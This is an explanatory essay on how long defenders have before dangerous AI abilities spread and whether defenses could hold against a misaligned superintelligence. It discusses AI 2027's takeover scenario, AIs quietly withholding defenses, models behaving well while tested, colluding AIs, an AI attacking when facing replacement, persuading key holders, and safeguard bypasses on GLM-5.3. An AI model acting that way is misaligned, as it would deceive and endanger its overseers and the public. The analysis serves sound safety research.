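Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. But in the novice laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave little measurable help with hands-on work. In cyberattacks, AI improved faster than forecast. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in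 all 12 attempts.

### How long does the buffer last?

Open models trail the best closed models in general ability by about four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found this average for the period since January 2026. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated 4.4 months from different data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

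The lag seems somewhat longer for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a slightly longer lag, based on different tests. In early December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one new open-weight model 93 days behind and another 177 days behind.

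These estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the lag is shrinking overall. AISI's figures suggest the lag is shrinking for cyberattacks, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

The buffer may be longer in practice than these figures suggest. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier. A criminal could rent the bigger machines, but the rental company might notice.

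One recent buffer ended, at least in part, in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. (CAISI is the US government's center for testing AI.)

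In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

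GLM-5.3 did less well at carrying out whole attacks. The security company Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multistage scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3. The buffer was therefore about four months for writing this kind of exploit, and probably longer for complete attacks.

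Companies that had Mythos Preview during those months found many more flaws. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a study of 13 large American firms that got the model in April. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more than expected from a group of 26 large firms outside China. The 40% figure is probably the better guide, because those 26 firms have more in common with the 13. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and the study counted flaws disclosed, not how many customers had installed the fixes.

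### How long do defenses take?

The table compares some defenses with a buffer of six months, near the top of AISI's range for cyberattacks.

| Defense | How long it takes | What six months achieves at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch, most sectors | 60 to 90 days on average | Two or three rounds of patches |
| Installing a patch, health care | 491 days on average | Often not even one round |
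| Rewriting a large program in a safer language | 11 days for Bun with AI; about a year by hand | Programs with thorough tests and an engineer to supervise |
| The new US policy on DNA screening | 11 months from announcement to full effect | Only the suppliers that act early |
| Making 3.5 billion respirators | About 3 years | About 16% of them |
| Replacing industrial controllers | 10 to 15 years | 3% to 5% of them |
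| Renovating buildings | About 1% of buildings a year | 0.5% of them |

The respirator row uses the US output of one leading manufacturer, 3M, which was making roughly 95 million a month by late 2020. Several manufacturers working together would be faster. The controller row uses the typical lifetime in NIST's guide to securing operational technology. Office computers, by comparison, last three to five years. The last row uses the European Commission's estimate for energy renovations, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly owners would replace ventilation.

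The table leaves out vaccines, because most of the work on one for a new virus has to wait until the virus appears.

Patching looks manageable in most sectors, but new flaws keep appearing, so it never ends. AI has also made the days before a patch arrives more dangerous. Firefox's developers put security fixes into the program's public code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read the fix and work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla could reduce the danger by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, which is much easier than making every hospital install updates faster.

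A surge of newly found flaws can also overwhelm the people who respond to them. So many serious vulnerabilities became public in October 2026 that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that security teams were under strain, but he takes this as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of reported vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. If he is right, the patching times in the table could lengthen just as attackers get better tools.

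### How quickly are AI attackers improving?

Researchers often measure a model's cyber ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. At the time of the Lyptus study, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

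Suppose a hospital takes the average 491 days to install a patch. If AI ability doubles every eight months, the length of task AI can complete grows from three hours to 12 during that wait, or to 21 at Lyptus's faster rate. The patch closes one flaw, but by then attackers can do much more with the flaws that remain.

Lyptus's figures also suggest that an attacker might make up the lag by paying for more computing. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers gave it five times as many tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which would cover the entire lag if open-weight models gain as much.

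Newer models have improved faster than AISI expected. Its July analysis described the gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April as some of the largest since it began testing in 2023. The December results from Zero Energy, a network with no deliberately planted attack route, were another surprise. The models had to invent methods as they went. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time it finished a run, but took nearly three times as long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

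The test was easier than attacking a well-run company. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alerts, some of Windows' protections were off, and a setup mistake let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended. A security official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But AISI considers its results a minimum, because the models might have done better with a larger budget or human guidance.

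### No buffer against the first model

The adaptation buffer protects against people who have to wait for a dangerous ability to spread, but a misaligned frontier model would already have that ability. Only defenses already in place when the model first acts would help against it. Toner says that her argument is about misuse, and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people.

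Testing before release might reveal the danger, but a model could already do harm during the tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, so testers need secure computers. AISI's test showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a network when told to. Testers also need to know whether a model would do this against its developers' wishes, which is harder to learn because a misaligned model might behave well while it suspects that it is being tested.

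The White House's voluntary process for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk has so far left out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This gap matters more for misuse than for misaligned AI, since the most capable models are currently closed.

Early access to a model also helps defenders less when the model itself may be the threat. Toner notes that defenders can sometimes use the best model to counter attacks by weaker ones, for example by designing vaccines against viruses that an older model helped to create. If they can't trust the best model, they have to rely on an older one. A company that had used GPT-5.6 Sol to check a network like Zero Energy would have found no way in and might have concluded that the network was safe, but the next models got in every time.

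Defenders can still use some of a suspect model's work. If it reports that a certain file crashes a program, anyone can check by opening the file in that program. Defenders can't as easily tell whether the model found a second flaw and withheld it.

Slowing the development of frontier models is the only one of these measures that gives defenders more time against every attacker. Delaying the release of open weights gives them longer to prepare for misuse, but it would not make a misaligned model inside a company's data center any less dangerous in the meantime. Buterin's proposed pause of one to two years would be long enough for the DNA screening policy to take effect. The average hospital patch would take about 16 months, however, and at the normal rate operators would replace only 7% to 20% of industrial controllers during the pause. A pause would therefore do little for the slowest defenses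 unless governments also paid to speed them up.

### Which defenses can be finished if AI progress is fast, and which if it is slow?

Toner says that if several new threats arrived together in less than a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances". Even if the most dangerous AI abilities arrive within about two years, hospitals could still install existing patches, and utilities could make offline backups and practice using them. Suppliers could screen DNA orders, and governments could buy reusable respirators for essential workers.

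AI would speed up software repair much more than hiring electricians or manufacturing filters. Fast progress would therefore leave physical defenses further behind software.

But there are quick, imperfect substitutes for many of the slow defenses. A water company can disconnect an old controller from the internet in an afternoon, long before it can afford a new one. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organizations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Schools can put portable filters in classrooms years before they renovate the ventilation. These measures cause some inconvenience. For example, someone may have to drive to a pump to operate it once its controller is offline.

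If the most dangerous abilities take ten or twenty years to arrive, as *AI as Normal Technology* suggests, nearly everything in the table could be done in time. Most controllers would be replaced on their normal schedule, and building codes could require better ventilation in new schools and major renovations. At the current European renovation rate, most existing buildings would still not have had a major renovation, so they would need portable filters or cheaper upgrades.

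Waiting to build defenses would be unsafe even if AI improved slowly. A controller that a utility buys in 2027 may still be running in 2042. If it can't check who is sending it commands, the utility will have to live with that weakness for 15 years or pay to replace it early. Buying a secure controller when the old one is due for replacement costs much less.

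## Would defenses hold against an AI more capable than its defenders?

People designed air filters, software patches and offline backups for threats they roughly understood, such as disease, criminals and storms. A superintelligence might get around them in ways nobody had considered. The most detailed public debate about whether defenses could still hold began in 2025 with a scenario.

### The ending of AI 2027

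In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published AI 2027, their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive over the next five years. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States slows down at a critical moment, its leading company makes sure people can follow its AI's reasoning, and life improves enormously. In the other, the company keeps racing against China, wrongly believing its AI is trustworthy.

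In the racing ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030. For about three months it builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. When people get in its way, it infects almost everyone with engineered diseases that cause no symptoms until it triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin expects AI to improve more slowly than that, but his July 2025 reply set the question of speed aside. He objected that the scenario gives the attacker almost unlimited powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same, even though scientists in it cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters, lamps and disease sensors in buildings by then.

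He similarly argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies working at thousands of times human speed could not write code without serious flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This shows that such an AI could write secure software, but not that it would choose to.

Buterin names three preconditions for collective defenses to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
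- Consensus-1 cannot hack the defenses of every country or city at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to mount a defense.

He thinks the first could go either way, since governments could all come to depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or could combine local and open-source technology. He is hopeful about the second because he expects software to eventually favor defenders. For the third, he relies on a more fragmented internet and on personal AI systems that warn people when someone is manipulating them.

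All three have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent (both invented assumptions), the chance that all three hold would be only about a third.

### When an untrusted AI builds the defenses

The AI researcher Abram Demski, commenting under Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, pointed out that in the scenario every advanced defense would come from AI, and the best AIs are allied with one another. If a defense stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or build a poor version. Adding more companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods and data, which could produce similar flaws.

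Kokotajlo adds that the companies best placed to build rival defenses might no longer exist. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The world would still get remarkable new technologies, but misaligned systems would produce nearly all of them.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change the balance of power, replied that holding back is risky for the AI, because people might notice. A company's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was untrustworthy, and could train it to do better. Davidson doubted that a company would go to this trouble, and was unsure how much it would help.

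Kokotajlo answered that a missing project rarely looks suspicious enough to act on. He gave OpenAI as an example. Its leaders could be developing ways to stop a few people from gaining unaccountable power, and outside experts could list good ideas that the company isn't pursuing, but most people don't conclude that its leaders are evil. An AI could likewise run dozens of useful defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

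Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought employees would have much more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. He thought it would be closer to the power the US government and most of civil society would have if they pressed the company together. Kokotajlo accepted that the outcome would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior staff. Both sides therefore agree that suspicion would help, but disagree about whether the people in charge would be suspicious in time.

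Distrustful defenders could favor defenses they can check for themselves.

| Defense an AI might design | How people could check it | What the check would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Air filter or ultraviolet lamp | Measure the particles or live microbes in a room before and after | Whether the AI knew of a much better design |
| Program with a mathematical proof | Run a small proof checker that people wrote | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
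| Vaccine | Run a clinical trial | Whether it works against a pathogen nobody has seen |
| System that watches for attacks | Test it with known attacks | Whether it would report an attack by the AI that designed it |

Filters and lamps do best because they are simple and work the same way every day. A monitoring system does worst because it has to recognize attacks that differ from the tests. Decisions about what to build are also hard to check, so human experts would need to keep setting priorities even if AI did most of the engineering.

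Thane Ruthenis, a more pessimistic commenter, thinks even a mathematical proof would not be enough, because he expects a superintelligence to exploit mistakes in the proof checker or in how people understand the result. Nobody can rule this out for complicated tools, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a lamp that kills bacteria in a laboratory test.

### Is a lead of six months enough?

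Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic if one group gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants advanced AI to spread enough to keep a balance of power, though he doesn't want anyone to speed up development of the most advanced models just because they are open. He also thinks joining a leading laboratory to help it win is risky, because nobody could resist a single dominant AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

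Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI would be dangerous but fears that a six-month lead would be decisive once AI is speeding up its own development. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take that company more than three months.

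Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters less when building physical infrastructure takes years, and that a takeover might take years too. Both may be right about different kinds of attack. An attacker can use a better hacking tool the same day, and a defender six months behind may never catch up. But an army of robots needs mines, factories and electricity, and setting these up would give slightly weaker opponents time to notice and respond.

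Even if every country secures its networks, Consensus-1's army remains a problem for Buterin's argument. In Kokotajlo's example, France's power grid might resist any hacker, but France would still have to defeat robots and drones that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China. Good defenses could therefore prevent a sudden, complete victory, but Consensus-1 could still win a longer war.

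Governments could try to avoid this by buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single system controlled everything. Finnveden thinks they might well do this, but worries that all the systems could be misaligned and agree to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson responded that any one of them could do better by informing on the others, and that people could offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts. An AI planning to break the law would find it harder than people would to make believable promises to other AIs.

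Finnveden supports offering AIs such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. He also expects that once AIs are capable enough, people could no longer judge which of them was telling the truth. Ruthenis thinks no deal would last, because people couldn't enforce it once the AI stopped needing them. Davidson's argument is strongest while courts, money and soldiers still matter to the AI, so it would be better to make any offers early.

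### Could trustworthy AIs contain a bad one?

Even if a company built a trustworthy AI, that AI might not be able to protect everyone else. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do any intellectual task a person can) would fail to contain bad ones in many situations. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust a good AGI with enough power, and it may lack the necessary resources. Preventing a bad AGI from being built is safer than fighting it, but would require far more intrusive control.

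Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The other options he discusses are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or letting friendly AGIs defend the world without human permission. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would do such things, or do them well enough to avoid disaster.

The law would also restrict a defender more than an attacker. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares a defensive AI to existing institutions. An AI security company could protect its clients' computers but could do little to protect other people's. An AI police force could act more widely, but only after someone broke a law and only inside its own country. If an AI could gain control legally, for example by persuading people to hand it over, the police would have no grounds to stop it. A criminal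 AI could spend stolen money and run on hacked computers anywhere.

Defenders would have some advantages, such as public trust, legal sources of funding and help from the authorities. Governments could also give defensive AIs wider powers, which would make them more effective but also more dangerous if they were misaligned. Gruetzemacher finds the same problem in a proposal by Michael Vermeer of RAND for an AI that hunts down rogue AIs, because it would probably have to be as free of restrictions as the AI it was chasing.

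Byrnes makes a strong case against a plan to wait for bad AIs to appear and then rely on good ones to beat them, but a weaker one against hardening systems in advance. A utility can replace default passwords without special legal powers, and doing so removes one easy method of attack before any bad AI exists.

### Would an AI attack if it might fail?

Buterin does not expect defenses to give people a clean victory, but he thinks the risk of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. A simple calculation shows when that would work. An AI that weighs its options this way attacks only if:

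chance of success > (value of waiting − value of failing) ÷ (value of winning − value of failing)

Suppose a failed attack is worth 0 to the AI and complete control is worth 100. An AI that already runs much of the economy, and expects to keep doing so, might value waiting at 60, so it would attack only if its chance of success were above 60%. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might value waiting at 2, and would attack at any chance above 2%.

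If better defenses cut an attack's chance of success from 90% to 40%, they would deter the powerful AI but not the one about to be replaced. They would still help against that AI, because its attack would be more likely to fail.

Deterring a powerful AI might only postpone its attack. If it expected a 95% chance of success in three years, it could wait, and people might mistake its waiting for good behavior. To keep deterring it, defenses would have to improve at least as fast as the AI's position did.

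The calculation also depends on what the AI would count as failure. Kokotajlo suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in AI 2027, perhaps more like a war than a single strike, but still expects the AI to be stronger. If a tenth of humanity survived and the AI kept its factories, it might not consider the attack a failure. To deter it, the survivors would need to be able to take something from it, for instance by cutting power to its data centers. The AI would also have to believe they would do it, which is another reason for the fallbacks Gruetzemacher recommends.

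People could also give an AI more reason to wait rather than attack. Davidson notes that some AIs might get most of what they want from modest resources. A credible offer of those resources might keep such an AI from attacking even when it had a good chance of winning. The offer would do little to deter an AI that always wanted more. Nor would any of this deter an AI that overestimated its chances of winning.

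### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Researchers at RAND have tried to base security on limits that no attacker could change, however intelligent. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon began this work in 2025 with *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which looked for fundamental limits on what an AI could achieve. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, then proposed safeguards based on limits in computing, information and the physical world.

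The method comes from security engineering. Engineers start with primitives, which are building blocks that rest on mathematics or physics, and combine them into protocols, the rules for using them. They add practices that keep the protocols usable by people, and a threat model, which is an exact description of what the attacker can do. Adapting this method to a superintelligence mostly requires changing the threat model.

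The clearest example is the one-time pad, an old way of encrypting messages. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the number 74, and they share a secret random number, 58. Alice adds the two numbers digit by digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Seven plus five is 12, which leaves 2, and four plus eight is also 12, so she sends 22. Bob subtracts 58 the same way and gets 74.

Someone who intercepts 22 but doesn't know the secret number learns nothing except the message's length. Every message from 00 to 99 is equally consistent with 22, because for each one exactly one secret number would produce it. A more intelligent eavesdropper would therefore do no better. This holds only if the secret number is truly random and as long as the message, and Alice and Bob use it only once.

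Ordinary encryption is more convenient but offers a weaker guarantee. A common type has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. A machine testing a billion billion keys each second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a superintelligence might be better at finding one.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a scenario in which an AI called AIvan tries to read Alice's messages to Bob. They give AIvan increasingly powerful abilities, from finding stored keys to discovering new physics. Alice and Bob respond by keeping their keys offline, shielding their equipment to stop it leaking radio signals, switching to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad. With each step, AIvan needs more time, computing or energy and is more likely to be noticed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim that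 any defense is perfect, and they present the idea that safeguards can be reliable as a hypothesis for engineers to test.

People have already defeated safeguards like these without superhuman help. Stuxnet crossed an air gap. One-time pads are mathematically unbreakable if no page is reused, but in the 1940s the Soviets mistakenly printed some pages more than once, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of secret messages. An AI looking for such mistakes would probably find more of them than people do.

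This is a good reason not to rely on existing safeguards as they are, but it doesn't show that better ones must fail. The Soviet messages encrypted with pages that were never reused stayed secret. Engineers can prevent some human mistakes, for example by having a machine destroy each page of the pad after use.

A bigger difficulty is that physical limits can protect a code or a switch much more easily than they can protect a whole society. Secrecy is unusually easy to protect because Alice and Bob only need to keep AIvan from learning something. A power company has to let commands in, buy replacement parts and serve millions of strangers, and no theorem guarantees that none of these will do harm.

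Robots could weaken the physical limits too, because an AI that controlled them could operate switches that work only by hand. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. They recommend building specialized robots instead of generally capable ones, requiring a minimum level of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A warehouse robot that runs on rails, for example, couldn't enter a substation. But general-purpose robots are likely to be more useful, so a country that banned them might fall behind its competitors.

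### Keeping control recoverable

Gruetzemacher applies the RAND work to the worst cases. His definition of loss of control covers situations where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Emergency plans are useful only when control can still be regained. For cases where it would be impossible, he proposes changing the world beforehand so that control could still be regained, even at great cost.

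His method is to list every situation in which people could never regain control, then find what would have to be true for people to recover from each one, starting with the easiest. In one of his examples, robots would stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorization from equipment under human control. The robots' hardware would enforce this rule, so new software could not remove it. An AI might still take over a million robots, but they would stop when their authorization ran out. The measure would fail if the AI controlled the equipment that issued the authorizations or could build its own robots.

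The aim is to remove the attacks an AI could count on, leaving only those that might fail or expose it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to plan for AI adversaries as well as human ones. He also wants them to monitor equipment used to engineer organisms, which would hinder terrorists too.

He acknowledges that the framework does not yet cover how to detect an incident or confirm that it is real. Many of the measures would also have little effect unless most countries adopted them, and it isn't clear which organization could lead the work. Demski's objection also applies here. People can list only the situations they think of, and he expects a superintelligence to have a better plan than any on the list. Even an incomplete list would make a takeover harder, but nobody could tell how much harder.

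### Persuading the people who hold the keys

Any system that people use must give someone access, so an AI that can't break its security may try to persuade a person who has that access. Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe people as a side channel, a way to get around a security system without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is uncertain to work and risks detection.

One way to apply their rule that several people must act together is to split a key into five shares, each held by a different person, so that any three shares can rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it. Suppose an AI approaches the five people one at a time, and each has a 10% chance of giving up their share, a 45% chance of refusing and reporting the approach, and a 45% chance of refusing and saying nothing. With these invented numbers, the AI would collect three shares before anyone reported it about 0.4% of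 the time, and someone would report it about 95% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how persuasive the AI is. If 90% of people gave in, and the rest were equally likely to report it or stay silent, the same scheme would fail about 85% of the time.

Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The best-known early experiment is the AI box game, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played an AI locked in a computer and tried, using only text, to persuade another person to release it. He reported winning three of five games, but he kept the conversations secret, and the players had only modest sums at stake.

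The newest evidence comes from much larger organizations, AISI and the University of Oxford. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are the more informative result, because people can say they have changed their minds without meaning it, but donating costs them money.

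Asking for a donation is still very different from asking a guard to break a rule. Giving to charity is legal, and most people approve of it. A guard who opens the wrong door could lose their job or go to prison, and has usually been trained to refuse. The experiments show that AI can already beat skilled people at ordinary persuasion, but they don't show how often AIvan would succeed.

An AI also doesn't need to persuade any particular person if it can talk to millions. If it talked to 10 million people and won over one in 1,000, it would gain 10,000 helpers. Splitting a key among several people protects against this only if few people hold shares and outsiders can't easily reach them, and it doesn't protect the public's willingness to defend itself.

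Buterin wants people facing a super-persuasive AI to have a slightly less capable AI on their side, running on their own device and loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that looks for scams and false rumors. Since few people may adopt such tools in time, he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most.

Kokotajlo replied that in the scenario nobody has a trustworthy AI that is only slightly weaker. American leaders would not trust a Chinese one, which would be misaligned anyway. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were already reports of chatbots feeding people's delusions, and asked why nobody had first built an AI to talk those people out of them.

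Some defenses work even if the AI isn't trustworthy. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The employee thought several colleagues had approved the payments. Requiring colleagues to meet in person before large payments would have stopped this fraud, and a compulsory one-day delay would have given the employee time to check. Such rules work less well if the AI can persuade the people who write them, since managers under pressure to save time may welcome a reason to drop them.

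### Below, near and far above human experts

Ordinary defenses, where people use them, should mostly hold against an AI less capable than human experts. Such an AI has to rely on exposed passwords, known flaws and careless staff, and experts can check any defensive work it does. Its main advantage is numbers. A single weak agent is easy to stop, but a few hundred working together can try every login and find the one somebody forgot to protect.

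An AI about as capable as the best experts would be much more dangerous, because it could run as thousands of copies around the clock and combine skills that no single person has. The outcome would depend on whether people had prepared, whether anyone was watching for attacks, and whether rival AIs were close behind. Deterrence, split keys and physical switches should be most valuable at this level, because the AI would be unsure of winning. Above this level, people could no longer expect to understand most of the defenses that AI designed for them.

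Against an AI far more capable than any expert, people can have confidence only in defenses that don't depend on outthinking it. A one-time pad would still keep a secret, and a filter would still trap particles. Such defenses might help some people survive, but they would not be enough to keep people in control. A grandmaster with an extra queen should beat a much stronger chess computer because the computer has to follow the rules of chess, but in a real conflict the AI could look for actions that nobody knew were possible.

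The researcher Seth Herd, commenting on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, expects defenses like Buterin's to work against human-level AI but to provide only months to years of extra safety against superintelligence. That time could be valuable if people used it to learn how to make the next systems trustworthy. Kokotajlo wants international control over how companies develop AGI. Buterin also supports slowing down, and considers superintelligence in ten years less risky than in three. He calls both his own arguments and AI 2027 speculative, and doesn't want anyone to treat either as close to certain.

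## Do these defenses help when AI gains influence gradually?

Most of these defenses help very little, because they keep attackers out or limit the damage attackers do, and gradual loss of control can happen without an attacker. Some other measures address this danger more directly, such as keeping enough people who can do the work without AI. Relying on AI to run the defenses could make the danger worse.

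### Why governments and markets need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work. AI could remove that dependence, and with it much of the reason these systems respond to what people want.

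Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most firms therefore make money by selling to people, who pay with their wages. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence over what firms make.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to carry out his orders, and an automated police force would remove that limit on his power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to that in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens, so they can more easily ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

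Ideas have also needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such a belief in circulation without them.

No AI has to plan any of this. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Fixing one problem can also create another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could lead to human extinction and that nobody has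 a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Governments sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Politicians court retired people because they vote. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. But an election matters only if officials, judges and police officers respect the result, and AI might replace many of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still had to check AI's work, governments would still need them.

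### Why firewalls and air filters don't help

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets help with housing. The city's firewall, which controls connections into its network, lets the system in because the city has approved it. There is no software flaw to patch, and air filters don't affect who decides the applications.

Good security protects whatever arrangement is in place, including one in which residents have lost their influence. Making the AI more obedient wouldn't solve this either because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, each system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

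### Slow capture and automatic halts

Gruetzemacher classifies this danger as an accidental loss of control, meaning one that no AI intends. He sorts such accidents by how fast AI systems interact and how deeply society has built them into its institutions.

| | AI not deeply built in | AI deeply built in |
|---|---|---|
| Fast interactions | Cascade event: a chain reaction among AI systems outruns human oversight | Emergent autonomous dynamics: AI systems across several sectors reinforce one another in ways that look like an attack |
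| Slow interactions | Minor failures of oversight that people can easily correct | Slow capture: people lose control over years as dependence grows, skills fade and oversight weakens |

He recommends that leaders escalate deliberately against a rogue AI, authorizing each step and keeping it in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone, because the AI will adapt. Accidents have no opponent, so they usually stop once the systems are disconnected from one another. He prefers circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic halts that engineers set up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them, so he thinks governments could introduce them for AI without much political difficulty.

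A short trading halt can help a stock market recover from a sudden fall. On May 6, 2010, American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, partly because of automated trading. An automatic five-second pause in one heavily traded futures contract gave buyers time to return, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. But a badly designed halt can cause panic. When China introduced automatic halts in January 2016, investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators dropped the system within a week.

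Circuit breakers suit a cascade much better than slow capture. A trading halt works because prices suddenly cross a line. In slow capture, city staff might decide 90% of housing cases one year, 80% the next and 70% the year after, without any day looking like an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. A government could attach a rule to such a figure, for example by banning new AI contracts in any office where people review fewer than half of the decisions.

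A quick reset also depends on people being able to manage while the system is off. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the AI by default. That is reasonable for a trading program, but in a hospital it is safe only if staff can still do what the AI was doing.

### Keeping the option to leave

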